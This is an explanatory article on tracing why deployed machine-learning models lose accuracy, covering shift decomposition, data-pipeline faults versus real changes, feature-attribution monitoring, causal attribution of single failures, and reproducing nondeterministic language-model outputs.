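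These methods also treat the model as fixed. If the service installed a new version between the two periods, part of the change in performance could come from the model. *TRACE* (2026) addresses this case with four terms, one for the difference between the two models, one for the shift in inputs, and two for how well each model generalises beyond its training data. The terms give an upper limit on the change in error but need not add up to it, so an analyst can't read them as shares of the change.

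Even when all the assumptions hold, estimates can be very noisy. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which the exact share of one mechanism was 0.169. With 1,000 samples, the typical error of their preferred estimator was about 0.18, larger than the share itself. The error was about 0.12 with 10,000 samples and about 0.04 with 50,000. The estimates are noisy partly because the method multiplies estimated weights together, so errors in one weight affect the rest. Later methods combine reweighting with direct predictions of the model's error, which makes them less sensitive to mistakes in either. In simulations of this approach by Feng and colleagues, confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as intended once the samples were large enough.

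Small samples are common in medicine. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using scans of 53 patients from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. In one experiment, they trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's. In the other, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. They measured performance with the Dice score, which shows how well two outlines overlap. The table gives the average contributions to the change in this score, with standard deviations.

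| What the researchers changed | Share for annotation | Share for image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| The centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

On average, the larger share went to whatever the researchers had changed. But every standard deviation is larger than its average, so the result for any one pair of annotators or group of scans could easily be the opposite. Gordaliza and colleagues also note that real medical data differ in several ways at once, and they call for tests on artificial data where the true shares are known.

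### From a share to a repair

If the price cut accounts for 4 of the 10 points lost, retraining won't necessarily win back 4 points, because that share describes how the old model responds to the change in the data, and a repair usually produces a different model.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the Midwestern United States, deliberately leaving out many of the older patients, and tested it in the South. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0366 higher (worse) in the South than in the Midwest. The difference in age accounted for 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%. When they added more older patients from the Midwest to the training data and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%, more than the share attributed to age. Both percentages are rough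 because the test included only 250 patients from the South.

The census experiments show larger differences. When the training data contained too many young people, the three terms add up to a fall of about 7.5 points, but reweighting raised accuracy by 11 points. When the data contained only young people, the fall was about 17 points, and adding people of all ages recovered 7 points.

The type of change can still suggest which repair to try first. Cai and colleagues recommend reweighting the old training data when familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, collecting more examples when the model meets inputs it rarely saw in training, and gathering new labels or adding features when the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Their results show that this is only a rough guide. In the case with too many young people, the term for rare inputs was the largest, which suggests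 collecting more data, but reweighting worked well because the training set already included some older people.

Changing the model may not fix some losses. The streaming model makes more mistakes about new customers partly because they have little listening history. If a promotion brings in more new customers, errors rise even if the model is already as good as the data allow, and reweighting would help little. In the brain-scan study, a loss attributed to annotation may mean that two experts draw lesions differently. The hospitals would then need to agree on a standard before anyone changes the model.

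Feng and colleagues make a similar point about hospital diagnoses. A diagnosis may become more common because more patients have the condition, in which case retraining could help, or because staff record it differently, in which case it may be better to change how they record it. The calculation could attribute the same share of the fall in performance to the diagnosis in both cases.

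## Did the world change, or did the data pipeline break?

Suppose the streaming service's recorded average listening time falls sharply in one week. If many subscribers are away for a school holiday, the figure will recover by itself, so the service should wait. If a competitor's price cut has drawn listeners away permanently, the model needs retraining on newer examples. If a join in the data pipeline has failed, engineers need to repair it.

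Retraining is sometimes the wrong response and can make a model worse. In focus groups that Leest and colleagues held in 2025, a practitioner said that passing events often got into the team's training data. The retrained model adapted to the temporary pattern, then did worse once it disappeared. Retraining after a failed join carries a similar risk. Many customers with zero recorded hours would be active listeners who renew, so the new model would associate zero hours with a fairly good chance of renewal. After someone repaired the join, the model would underestimate the risk of losing customers who had really stopped listening.

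### The same records from two causes

Leest and colleagues (2026) separate two processes. Customers' behavior produces the actual features *X*, and whether they then leave or stay is the outcome *Y*. The data pipeline then records *X* as *X*\*. A change in customers alters *P*(*X*, *Y*), while a data-integrity fault alters *P*(*X*\* | *X*). Either change can produce the same *X*\*, which is all the model receives.

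Suppose 10% of customers normally play no music, and 20% of them leave, compared with 5% of active customers. One week, 55% of the records show zero hours, and the model flags all of those customers. Perhaps half of the active customers have stopped listening and now leave as often as other inactive people. Then 20% of the flagged customers will leave, and the model is right about those. But perhaps the join failed for a random half of all customers. Then only 10 of every 55 flagged customers are really inactive, and the model is right about only 8% of the 55, although the records are identical in both cases.

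Leest and colleagues tested how much this matters when a team estimates performance without recent labels. They compared three estimates of the F1 score for a model that predicts cancellations:

- The baseline assumed that the score had not changed.
- Importance weighting adjusted the old labelled customers to match the current mix.
- Optimal transport, which *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) applies to model monitoring, matched recent customers with old ones at the smallest total change in features. It then gave each recent customer the old customer's label.

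They simulated a change in behaviour by drawing less active users more often, and simulated a failed join by setting the activity features to zero for a random half of the rows. The table shows the error in the estimated F1 score (which ranges from 0 to 1), averaged over 30 random draws.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
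| The join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting did well when behaviour changed, because customers with the same recorded features still left as often as before. After the failed join, it treated active listeners with zero recorded hours as if they were inactive. In the numerical example, it would predict that 20% of these customers leave, when the true figure is 8%. Its error was 0.16, which was worse than the error from assuming no change.

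Optimal transport assumes that the records have changed and the outcomes have not, so it did well after the failed join. When behaviour changed, it matched many newly inactive customers with previously active ones, most of whom had renewed, and so missed the rise in cancellations. An error of 0.41 makes the estimate nearly useless.

When both changes happened, each method got part of the shift wrong and did worse than the baseline. The baseline's error was smaller than in either of the other scenarios, probably because the two changes happened to push the F1 score in opposite directions. More cancellations among the flagged customers would raise the score, and the failed join would lower it.

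### Recreating a fault on old data

Engineers who know what broke can introduce the same fault into old records and test how well the model performs on them. They already have labels for these customers, which remain correct because a recording error doesn't change who left. Leest and colleagues show how to do this for six kinds of fault.

| Fault | What the pipeline must log | How to recreate it on old records |
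|---|---|---|
| A field is empty more often | Whether the field was empty | Blank it at the current rate and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does |
| A join fails | Whether each row found a match | Blank all the features from the joined table together |
| A daily snapshot is out of date | The snapshot's age | Substitute values from an older snapshot |
| Processing of live events falls behind | The length of the delay | Remove the latest events and recompute the features |
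| A lookup changes, such as the one from payment code to payment type | The lookup's inputs and outputs | Estimate the new mapping from recent records and apply it to the old inputs |
| A software update changes several features | Which version processed each row | Assign versions in their current proportions and recompute the features |

The next step is to recreate the change in customers by importance weighting, using only features that the fault has not affected. If the listening snapshot is out of date, for example, the service can weight by age and country but not by hours of listening. After a failed join, it can also use the affected features from rows where the join worked, provided that the join failed equally often for all types of customer.

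The team then runs the model on the altered records and scores it against the old labels, using the weights. The result is an estimate of current performance. To find out what a repair is worth, the team repeats the test with one fault undone and everything else left as it is now:

gain from repair = performance with the fault undone − current performance

Suppose the estimated F1 score is 0.50 with an out-of-date snapshot and a failed join. Fixing only the snapshot would raise it to 0.51, while fixing only the join would raise it to 0.57, so the engineers should repair the join first. Which repair should come first depends on the current customers. For instance, a fault in the listening history matters less if most of them are new and have little history.

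### How accurate the estimates are

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets from a benchmark called TableShift and on records of music subscriptions, New York taxi trips and loans. These data already contained real differences between places or periods. The researchers added the faults themselves, so they could measure each fault's true effect. The table gives average errors in the estimated F1 score, in points out of 100. (Taxi trips are missing because F1 applies only to yes-or-no predictions.)

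| Data and type of fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Recreate both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| TableShift, changed definitions | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Subscriptions, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Subscriptions, out-of-date values | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Subscriptions, changed definitions | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
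| Loans, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Loans, changed definitions | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Recreating both changes gave the best estimates except on the loans, where assuming no change was slightly better. (For plain accuracy, recreating both changes did best on the loans too.) But the estimates are still rough. On the subscription data they were off by about 7 to 8 points on average, which is too much for a team that wants to detect a fall of 4 points.

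The method is more useful for choosing repairs. Repairing missing values in the subscription data changed the F1 score by 3.3 points on average, and the estimated gain was off by 1.6 points. Across all datasets and faults, the typical error was between about a third and two-thirds of the typical gain. The estimates are therefore accurate enough to tell a valuable repair from a trivial one, but not to rank two similar ones. Ignoring changes in the population made the estimates less accurate in every comparison.

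The researchers simulated twelve weeks at the streaming service and added five faults that came and went. In week 6, the join with the customer-profile table failed for a large share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed payment lookup did more damage, so engineers who ranked faults by the number of affected records would have started with the wrong one.

In week 9, correcting a mix-up in currency units was by far the best repair. The method picked this repair, though it underestimated the gain. Without an adjustment for the changed mix of customers, it would have estimated a slight loss. In week 12, refreshing the out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancellations.

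The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. This drop was in the real data before the researchers added any faults, and its cause is unknown. One possible cause is concept drift, which the weighting can't reproduce.

The main tests were also easier than real life, because the researchers gave the method a correct list of the faults, which a team would first have to work out for itself. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, the errors grew as the researchers left more faults off the list. They didn't test what happens when engineers diagnose the wrong fault. The simulated pipelines were short, too, whereas a fault in a company's pipeline may pass through dozens of steps.

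### Finding the feature that changed

A large model can have thousands of features, so engineers need to narrow the search. If they have labels, they can use Shapley values to divide the model's errors among its features. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explainable AI for Trees* for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They trained it on one year of records from two hospitals and simulated its use over the next three years. For each feature, they plotted over time whether it improved or worsened the predictions.

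To test the plots, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the data. The swap did not visibly change the model's overall error, because few procedures took place in those rooms. But the plot for room 6 showed the feature switching abruptly from reducing the error to increasing it. A drift test could easily miss this fault. If two rooms are equally busy, swapping their labels leaves each room's share of procedures unchanged.

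The plots also revealed two problems that the researchers had not planted. Errors linked to general anaesthesia rose briefly because a broken link in one hospital's record system had left the anaesthesia field blank. Errors linked to a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, grew gradually because the hospital had started using faster equipment and specialised staff, which shortened the procedures. The first problem required fixing the record system and the second required retraining the model. The plots identified only the features involved, so the researchers had to go back to the hospital to learn the causes. Three examples can't show how often such plots raise false alarms.

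Engineers without labels can still track how strongly each feature influences the predictions. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an incident at Google in October 2019. An alert showed that one feature of a recommendation model had suddenly lost influence, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. An engineer quickly retrained the model, two other features gained influence, and the accuracy recovered. The cause, found later, was another team's infrastructure migration, which had left the feature missing from many examples. Retraining can therefore be a sensible stopgap for a data fault when other features carry similar information.

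This kind of monitoring can also miss serious problems. Taly and Sato give an example in which the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features equals 1. If the second feature is always 0 in the training data, the model learns to copy the first feature and ignore the second. If the second feature is then always 1 after deployment, every prediction is wrong, yet neither feature's influence has changed. Checking the feature's values would catch this, so Taly and Sato recommend monitoring both the values and the influence of features.

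Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues (2024), in *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI*, used shifts in influence to find corrupted features in Meta's advertising models. An investigation starts when the number of clicks or other responses that a model predicted differs too much from the number observed. It then has four steps:

1. Take records from before and during the problem, and replace each feature in each record with a default value. If the predicted probability changes from *p* to *p̃*, the feature's influence on that prediction is the size of log(*p̃*/*p*). (When the model predicts no response, the calculation uses 1 − *p* and 1 − *p̃*.)
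2. Combine these values into one importance score per feature, which is the median influence where it isn't zero, multiplied by the share of records where it isn't zero.
3. Rank the features by how much their scores changed.
4. Give the top 30 to an engineer, who looks for broken pipelines or other causes.

The same saved version of the model processes both sets of records, so a change in the model can't explain the difference. With 10,000 records in each set and 1,000 features, the calculation takes about 20 million runs of the model. Another method needs less computation because it measures only changes in the correlation between each feature and the predictions.

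The researchers compared the two methods on ten simulated faults and tested their own method on an eleventh based on a real incident. Their method put 15 of the 22 corrupted features (68%) in the top 30, while the correlation method found 7 of 20 (35%). The new method found at least one corrupted feature in all eleven cases, compared with five of ten for the correlation method. One corrupted feature is often enough, because features that fail together usually share a cause. Most of the features the new method missed had little influence to begin with. The sample is small, and in one case the correlation method found all three corrupted features while the new method found only one.

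Vishnampet and colleagues also tried running the method continuously to raise alerts, but too many of the alerts did not come from corrupted features. The method worked better for investigating problems engineers already knew about.

When an advertising model learns continuously from users' responses, a broken pipeline is harder to distinguish from a changed world. If a corrupted feature makes the model overrate certain advertisements, the system shows them more often, people ignore them, and those responses become training data. By the time someone repairs the feature, the model may have learned from weeks of distorted examples and may also need retraining.

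### Following the feature upstream

Once engineers have a suspect feature, they can trace it through its lineage, a record of the sources and processing steps that produced it. Many of the faults they find have little to do with machine learning. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) classified a decade of outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had more to do with spreading the work across many computers than with machine learning.

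A lineage graph shows which tables feed which features. When one team in the focus groups noticed a drop in the number of samples it was using, it checked the filters along its graph one at a time and quickly found the one that caused the drop.

In 2023, Meta described an internal tool called HawkEye that guides engineers through this search. When a product's main metrics fall, engineers look for models whose predictions got worse at the same time. They compare the timing with the release dates of each model's snapshots, the successive versions Meta deploys. Returning to an older snapshot may limit the damage while the search continues. HawkEye then ranks the features that might explain the change in predictions. Engineers follow the lineage graph upstream from those features, checking each step's statistics and any changes to its code or settings.

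The fault may also lie in the model. Meta's HawkEye tool compares the numbers inside a suspect model snapshot with those in earlier, stable snapshots. A large difference suggests bad training data or a training run that went wrong. Meta reports that HawkEye made debugging faster by an order of magnitude, but its account gives no underlying measurements.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* proposes to automate more of this reasoning and to include the outside world. Engineers would draw linked causal graphs of the system and its surroundings, then use Shapley shares or a similar method to find where a shift began. The search has up to three stages:

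- **Which part of the system changed?** The candidates are the data pipeline, the software that runs the model, and the application that acts on its predictions. Each usually belongs to a different team.
- **Which component within that part changed?** If most of the shift comes from a rise in errors while reading activity logs, for example, the engineers have found the cause.
- **Could an outside change explain it?** Engineers ask this when the trail leads back to the raw data. If listening fell after a service outage, the outage may be a sufficient explanation, and they can wait if it is over.

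The search can also end without an answer. If activity has changed but none of its known causes have, the reason may be an undetected fault or an outside influence missing from the graph. The proposal allows for this result, which is better than forcing a choice. But it has not yet been tested in experiments, and none of the practitioners in the focus groups used causal graphs of this kind in live monitoring. It would also require engineers to follow individual records from the raw data to the final decision, whereas existing lineage tools generally track whole tables or columns.

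### Faults that nobody recorded

All these methods can trace failures only to the parts of a pipeline that engineers log. If the streaming service doesn't log whether the join matched each customer, it can't recreate the failure on old records. Engineers using a causal graph without that step would attribute the shift to the listening feature, where the damage first becomes visible. They might then check every logged step, find nothing wrong, and conclude that people are listening less.

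Monitoring gaps often occur between teams. In four of the seven focus-group sessions, practitioners said incomplete coverage kept them from telling serious alerts from harmless ones. They saw strange predictions but had no measurements from the earlier steps, which other teams ran. One practitioner wanted data-quality checks at every handover. But more checks produce more false alarms, which one team reduced by acting only when several signals changed together, such as the share of empty values in a feature and the distribution of the predictions.

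A separate measurement of the same behaviour can help when the logs don't show the cause. The streaming service might pay record companies for each play and count those plays in another system. If the payments hold steady while recorded listening falls, the pipeline is probably broken. If the payments fall too, people are probably listening less, and the service still has to judge whether the change will last.

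## When can one wrong output be blamed on a particular input or event?

Tracing a rise in errors to a failed join shows that the failure made errors more common. It doesn't prove that the failure caused the error about any one customer, because the streaming model was already misjudging 10,000 customers each week before the join failed. Philosophers call the general claim type causality and the claim about a single case actual causality. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates type causality with the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, and actual causality with the claim that David's 30 years of smoking caused his cancer last year.

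A single wrong output matters most to the person it affects. If an update doubles the number of applicants a lending model wrongly rejects, one of them may want to know whether the old version would have approved their loan.

### The but-for test

Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) bases a philosophical theory on the same idea, holding that one event is a cause of another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. To judge what would have happened, Lewis considers a situation that lacks the first event but is otherwise as close as possible to the real one, which usually means leaving the past unchanged until just before that event. An engineer does something similar by rerunning a request with one thing changed.

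The test counts many things as causes, including the customer's question, since a chatbot would not have given its wrong answer if the customer had never asked. Lewis accepts this and offers no rule for choosing "the" cause, but he notes that people tend to choose causes that are unusual, controllable or blameworthy. Engineers usually compare what happened with how the system is supposed to work, so they blame the failed join rather than the customer.

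Some events fail the but-for test even though they contributed to the outcome. Suppose the streaming model flags customers whose risk score is above 0.50, and one customer should score 0.20. A failed join sets her listening hours to zero, which adds 0.40, and a faulty lookup records the wrong payment type, which adds 0.35. Her score is 0.95. Correcting only the hours lowers it to 0.55, and correcting only the payment type lowers it to 0.60, so she is flagged either way. Neither fault passes the test, even though she would not have been flagged if both had been corrected.

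Philosophers call a wrong output overdetermined when two faults were present and either would have been enough to produce it. Halpern's example of overdetermination is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinions about them. Halpern and Pearl's definition in *Causes and Explanations* (2005) counts each fault as a cause, because each would make the difference if the other were absent. Halpern's 2015 version counts the two faults together as the cause and each one as part of it. Under either definition, engineers have to repair both faults.

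### When one cause gets in first

In other cases one fault produces the failure and prevents another from doing so. Suppose the streaming service keeps recently used listening figures in a cache, a temporary store that it checks before the main database. Both the cache and the database hold a wrong value of zero for one customer. The service uses the cached zero and never checks the database. Without the cached entry, it would have fetched the zero from the database and made the same mistake.

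This is a case of preemption. The cached entry caused the error and the database fault did not, yet the but-for test gives the same result for both, because removing either one alone would not have prevented the error. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have.

Lewis's solution is to follow the chain of events. The wrong prediction depended on the zero that the cache supplied, and that zero depended on the cached entry, so the entry is a cause. No such chain leads from the database fault to the prediction. Lewis later revised the theory substantially in response to doubts about how it handles preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

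Halpern and Pearl instead describe the system with equations. Write *C* = 1 if the cache holds a wrong entry and *D* = 1 if the database does. (If *C* = 0, the cache has no entry.) Then:

- *U* = *C*: the service uses the cached value if there is one.
- *Q* = *D* × (1 − *U*): it uses the database's wrong value only if the cache is empty.
- *F* = max(*U*, *Q*): the prediction fails if either wrong value reaches the model.

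In the actual case, *C* and *D* are both 1, so *U* = 1, *Q* = 0 and *F* = 1. Changing *C* to 0 makes *Q* equal to 1, and the prediction still fails. Halpern's 2015 definition allows the analyst to hold other variables at their actual values. With *Q* held at 0, changing *C* to 0 gives *F* = 0, so the cached entry is a cause. Changing *D* to 0 leaves *F* at 1 whichever variables the analyst holds fixed, so the database fault is not a cause.

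The answer depends on including *U* and *Q* in the model. An analyst who recorded only the two faults and the failure would write *F* = max(*C*, *D*), the same equation as for the forest fire, and could not tell preemption from overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl accept that every causal claim is relative to a model. The streaming service's trace therefore has to record which store supplied the value.

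In these cases, an engineer who deletes the cached entry, reruns the prediction and gets the same wrong result might conclude that the cache was harmless, when another fault may have been enough to produce the error. To catch this, engineers have to remove suspected faults together as well as one at a time. With 20 suspects, testing every pair adds 190 tests to the 20 single ones, so engineers need some idea of which combinations are plausible.

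### From a failure rate to a single failure

Sometimes a company knows how often each version of its system fails but has not examined the individual failures. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out what can be inferred about a single case from such rates. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without an event, given that both happened.

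Suppose a chatbot company introduces an update by sending a random half of its requests to the new version. The old version fails on 0.5% of requests and the new one on 2%. Out of 100,000 requests to the new version, 2,000 fail. The old version would have failed on about 500 of the same 100,000 requests, but the rates don't show how many of those 500 are among the 2,000.

| Effect of the update | Fail on both versions | Fail only on the new one | Fail only on the old one | Share of the 2,000 failures that the old version would have avoided |
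|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never prevents a failure | 500 | 1,500 | 0 | 75% |
| Prevents some failures | 360 | 1,640 | 140 | 82% |
| Prevents every old failure | 0 | 2,000 | 500 | 100% |

The probability that a given failure would not have happened without the update therefore lies between 75% and 100%. In general, if the failure rate is *p*₀ without the event and *p*₁ with it, the probability of necessity is at least

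1 − *p*₀/*p*₁

which here is 1 − 0.5/2 = 75%. The upper limit is 100% unless *p*₁ is larger than 1 − *p*₀, which is rare for a working system. A doubled failure rate gives a lower limit of 50%, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a risk to more than double before holding someone responsible for an individual's illness.

The range of 75% to 100% rests on several assumptions:

- **The version a request went to was as good as random.** A comparison of the week before the update with the week after would not qualify if customers had started to ask harder questions.
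- **Each request would definitely fail or definitely succeed on each version.** The result also must not depend on which version handles other people's requests.
- **The two rates are accurate.** With 100,000 requests to each version, sampling error alone puts the lower limit anywhere from about 72% to 77%.
- **Nothing else is known about the failure.** The range applies to a failure picked at random from the 2,000.

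The probability is exactly 75% only if the update never prevents a failure, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This assumption may be reasonable for a poison but is doubtful for a learned model. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, compressing language models introduced many errors but also corrected many. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which applies the same theory to models that handle images and text, does not assume monotonicity, so it gives only a lower limit on the probability.

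Knowing more about the failed request can narrow the range, as *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows. Suppose a fifth of the chatbot's requests are not in English. The update raises the failure rate on these from 0.1% to 9.6% and lowers the rate on English requests from 0.6% to 0.1%, so the overall rate is still 0.5% before the update and 2% after it. The probability of necessity is then at least 99% for a failure on a non-English request, but could be anywhere from 0% to 100% for a failure on an English one. Accounting for language raises the lower limit across all the failures from 75% to 95%. Partial knowledge of the causal structure can tighten the limits further, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

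The calculation changes if customers choose the version themselves. Tian and Pearl give an invented example of a randomised trial in which 16 in 1,000 people die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. The non-users' deaths come to 14 for every 1,000 patients overall, which is also how many the trial shows would die if nobody took the drug. None of those who chose the drug would therefore have died without it, so the drug caused every death among them. The probability of necessity is 100% for these patients, while the trial's rates alone give a lower limit of only 12.5%. A company could similarly misjudge whether a new version caused a failure if it applied the results of a randomised test to customers who opted in.

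### Failures that would have happened anyway

The probability of necessity is a but-for measure, so it can give misleading results in cases of preemption. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) distinguish cases of disease that would not have occurred without an exposure from all the cases the exposure helped cause. They imagine 24 cases of leukaemia within 20 years among people exposed to radiation, when 18 would be expected without the exposure.

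Perhaps the radiation caused six cases and had nothing to do with the other 18. Or perhaps it made everyone's leukaemia start five years earlier. In that case it contributed to all 24 cases, although only the last six people would otherwise have stayed healthy to the end of the 20 years. Both explanations fit the same figures, but the radiation contributed to 25% of cases under the first and 100% under the second. Greenland and Robins conclude that researchers can't use rates to tell the two apart without strong biological assumptions.

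The same can happen with the chatbot's update. Suppose a new component crashes on some requests before they reach an old bug that would have crashed them anyway. The update caused those failures, but the old version would have failed on them too. Even if the update never prevents a failure, it could have caused more than 75% of the 2,000.

### Running the request again

If the company stored the failed requests, it can run them on the old version to see what that version would have done. When a system always gives the same output for the same input, one run answers the but-for question for one request. The company could also replay a random 200 of the 2,000 failures. If 164 of them succeed on the old version, the probability of necessity is about 82%, give or take 5 points. The middle row of the table would then apply, and the company would also learn that the update prevents about 140 failures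 in every 100,000 requests.

An update may contain several changes, such as a new model and new instructions for it. The company can run the failed request with each combination of old and new parts to see which change was responsible, or whether the failure occurs only with both.

The same approach works for parts of the input. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer the wrong deadline for a refund. The trace shows that the model received two documents with the customer's question, and that one was an outdated refund policy. An engineer can replace that document with the current policy, change nothing else, and rerun the request. If the answer is now right, the engineer should also test an unrelated document of the same length in place of the outdated policy. If the answer is wrong in that test, this would suggest that the model needed the current policy, rather than that the old one misled it.

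Software can search for a change that would have prevented the failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) looks for the scenario closest to the original in which an autonomous system does not fail, and tests candidates in simulation. If a small change prevents the failure, engineers learn what the failure depended on, but other changes might also have prevented it.

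A setting outside the input can also cause a wrong output. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 school mathematics problems with different limits on the length of its answers. It scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (words or parts of words) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Most of the eight-token answers were cut off before the model reached a result, which someone reading only those answers might have mistaken for poor arithmetic.

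### When an output is one draw from many

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce both right and wrong answers. If a request fails 30% of the time, an unchanged replay has a 70% chance of succeeding. An engineer who changes one document and gets a right answer on a single replay has therefore learned little about whether that document caused the failure.

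The engineer has to run the request repeatedly with the original document and with the changed one, then compare how often each version fails. If the original fails in 12 of 20 runs and the changed version in 1 of 20, the document clearly affects the failure rate. Even 20 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, the 95% confidence limit that the rule of three approximates. The engineer can also miss an intermittent bug in the serving software, such as a compiler error that appears only under certain conditions, if every test run happens to succeed.

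Randomness also makes the but-for test's meaning less clear. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token and is wrong 60% of the time with the outdated policy and 10% of the time without it. If it gave a wrong answer with the policy, the probability that it would have been right without the policy is 90%, assuming it sampled a new token independently.

But one could also hold the original draw fixed. For example, the software might pick a number from 1 to 100, and the model would be wrong if the number is 60 or less with the policy, or 10 or less without it. Because the model was wrong, the number must have been between 1 and 60. Without the policy, the model would have been right for 50 of those 60 numbers, a probability of 83%.

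Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a fresh draw is the right general meaning. Anyone who can use the model can test it, while holding the draw fixed requires access to how the software picks tokens. Holding the draw fixed also favours outputs close to the original. Beckers considers that useful for some purposes, such as comparing models with fewer runs, but a disadvantage when explaining an output, because the aim there is to find small changes that lead to a very different result. In this example the two figures differ little, and engineers would act on either.

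### Different answers at temperature zero

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The same request often gets different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the answer should not vary.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a large language model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

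The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model's calculation includes a huge number of such sums.

The lab found that the order of addition changes mainly because of how servers group requests. To save time, a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each processor core can work through a whole sum, but with a small one the software may split a sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which the user can't see or control. People often blamed the changing order on processors that work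 in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but the lab ruled this out as the main reason because the calculation gives identical results when the server processes exactly the same batch again.

As with quantization, a tiny difference can change the answer when the top two choices are nearly tied. In one example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different computer setup, "have" came first, by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the two answers can also differ.

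Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 setups with different batch sizes and different types and numbers of graphics processors. In a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. For the other three models, the standard deviation was 1.7 to 4.6 points. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points, but the variation practically disappeared with more precise 32-bit numbers. Small differences remained on some other tests even with 32-bit numbers.

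Thinking Machines Lab solved the batch problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition doesn't depend on batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The change slowed the service. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the lab had not put much effort into speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another project, LLM-42, which checks the calculation and redoes it if necessary, but only for requests that need a repeatable answer, so most users avoid the slowdown.

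### What a faithful replay has to restore

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices, controls the sampling but not the rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). To repeat a run exactly, a team has to reproduce both, along with everything else the output depended on.

| Source of differences | What the team has to restore |
|---|---|
| The request | The full text given to the model, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents |
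| The model | The exact version, temperature and limit on answer length |
| Random choices | The seed and the current position in the sequence of random numbers |
| Rounding | The hardware, number format and serving software, and either the same batch or calculations that don't depend on it |
| The outside world | The replies from databases and other tools, and the date if the system uses it |

Omitting even a small detail about the serving software can matter. When Verma changed only the part that performs a calculation called attention, the model's text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. A change in text doesn't necessarily change whether the answer is right, since a right answer can be worded in many ways.

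Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that a team can easily mistake a faulty replay for a good one. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which software tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state several times from identical snapshots with the same seed. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, so every copy drew the same wrong numbers. When the researchers also restored that position, all 24 states matched the original run.

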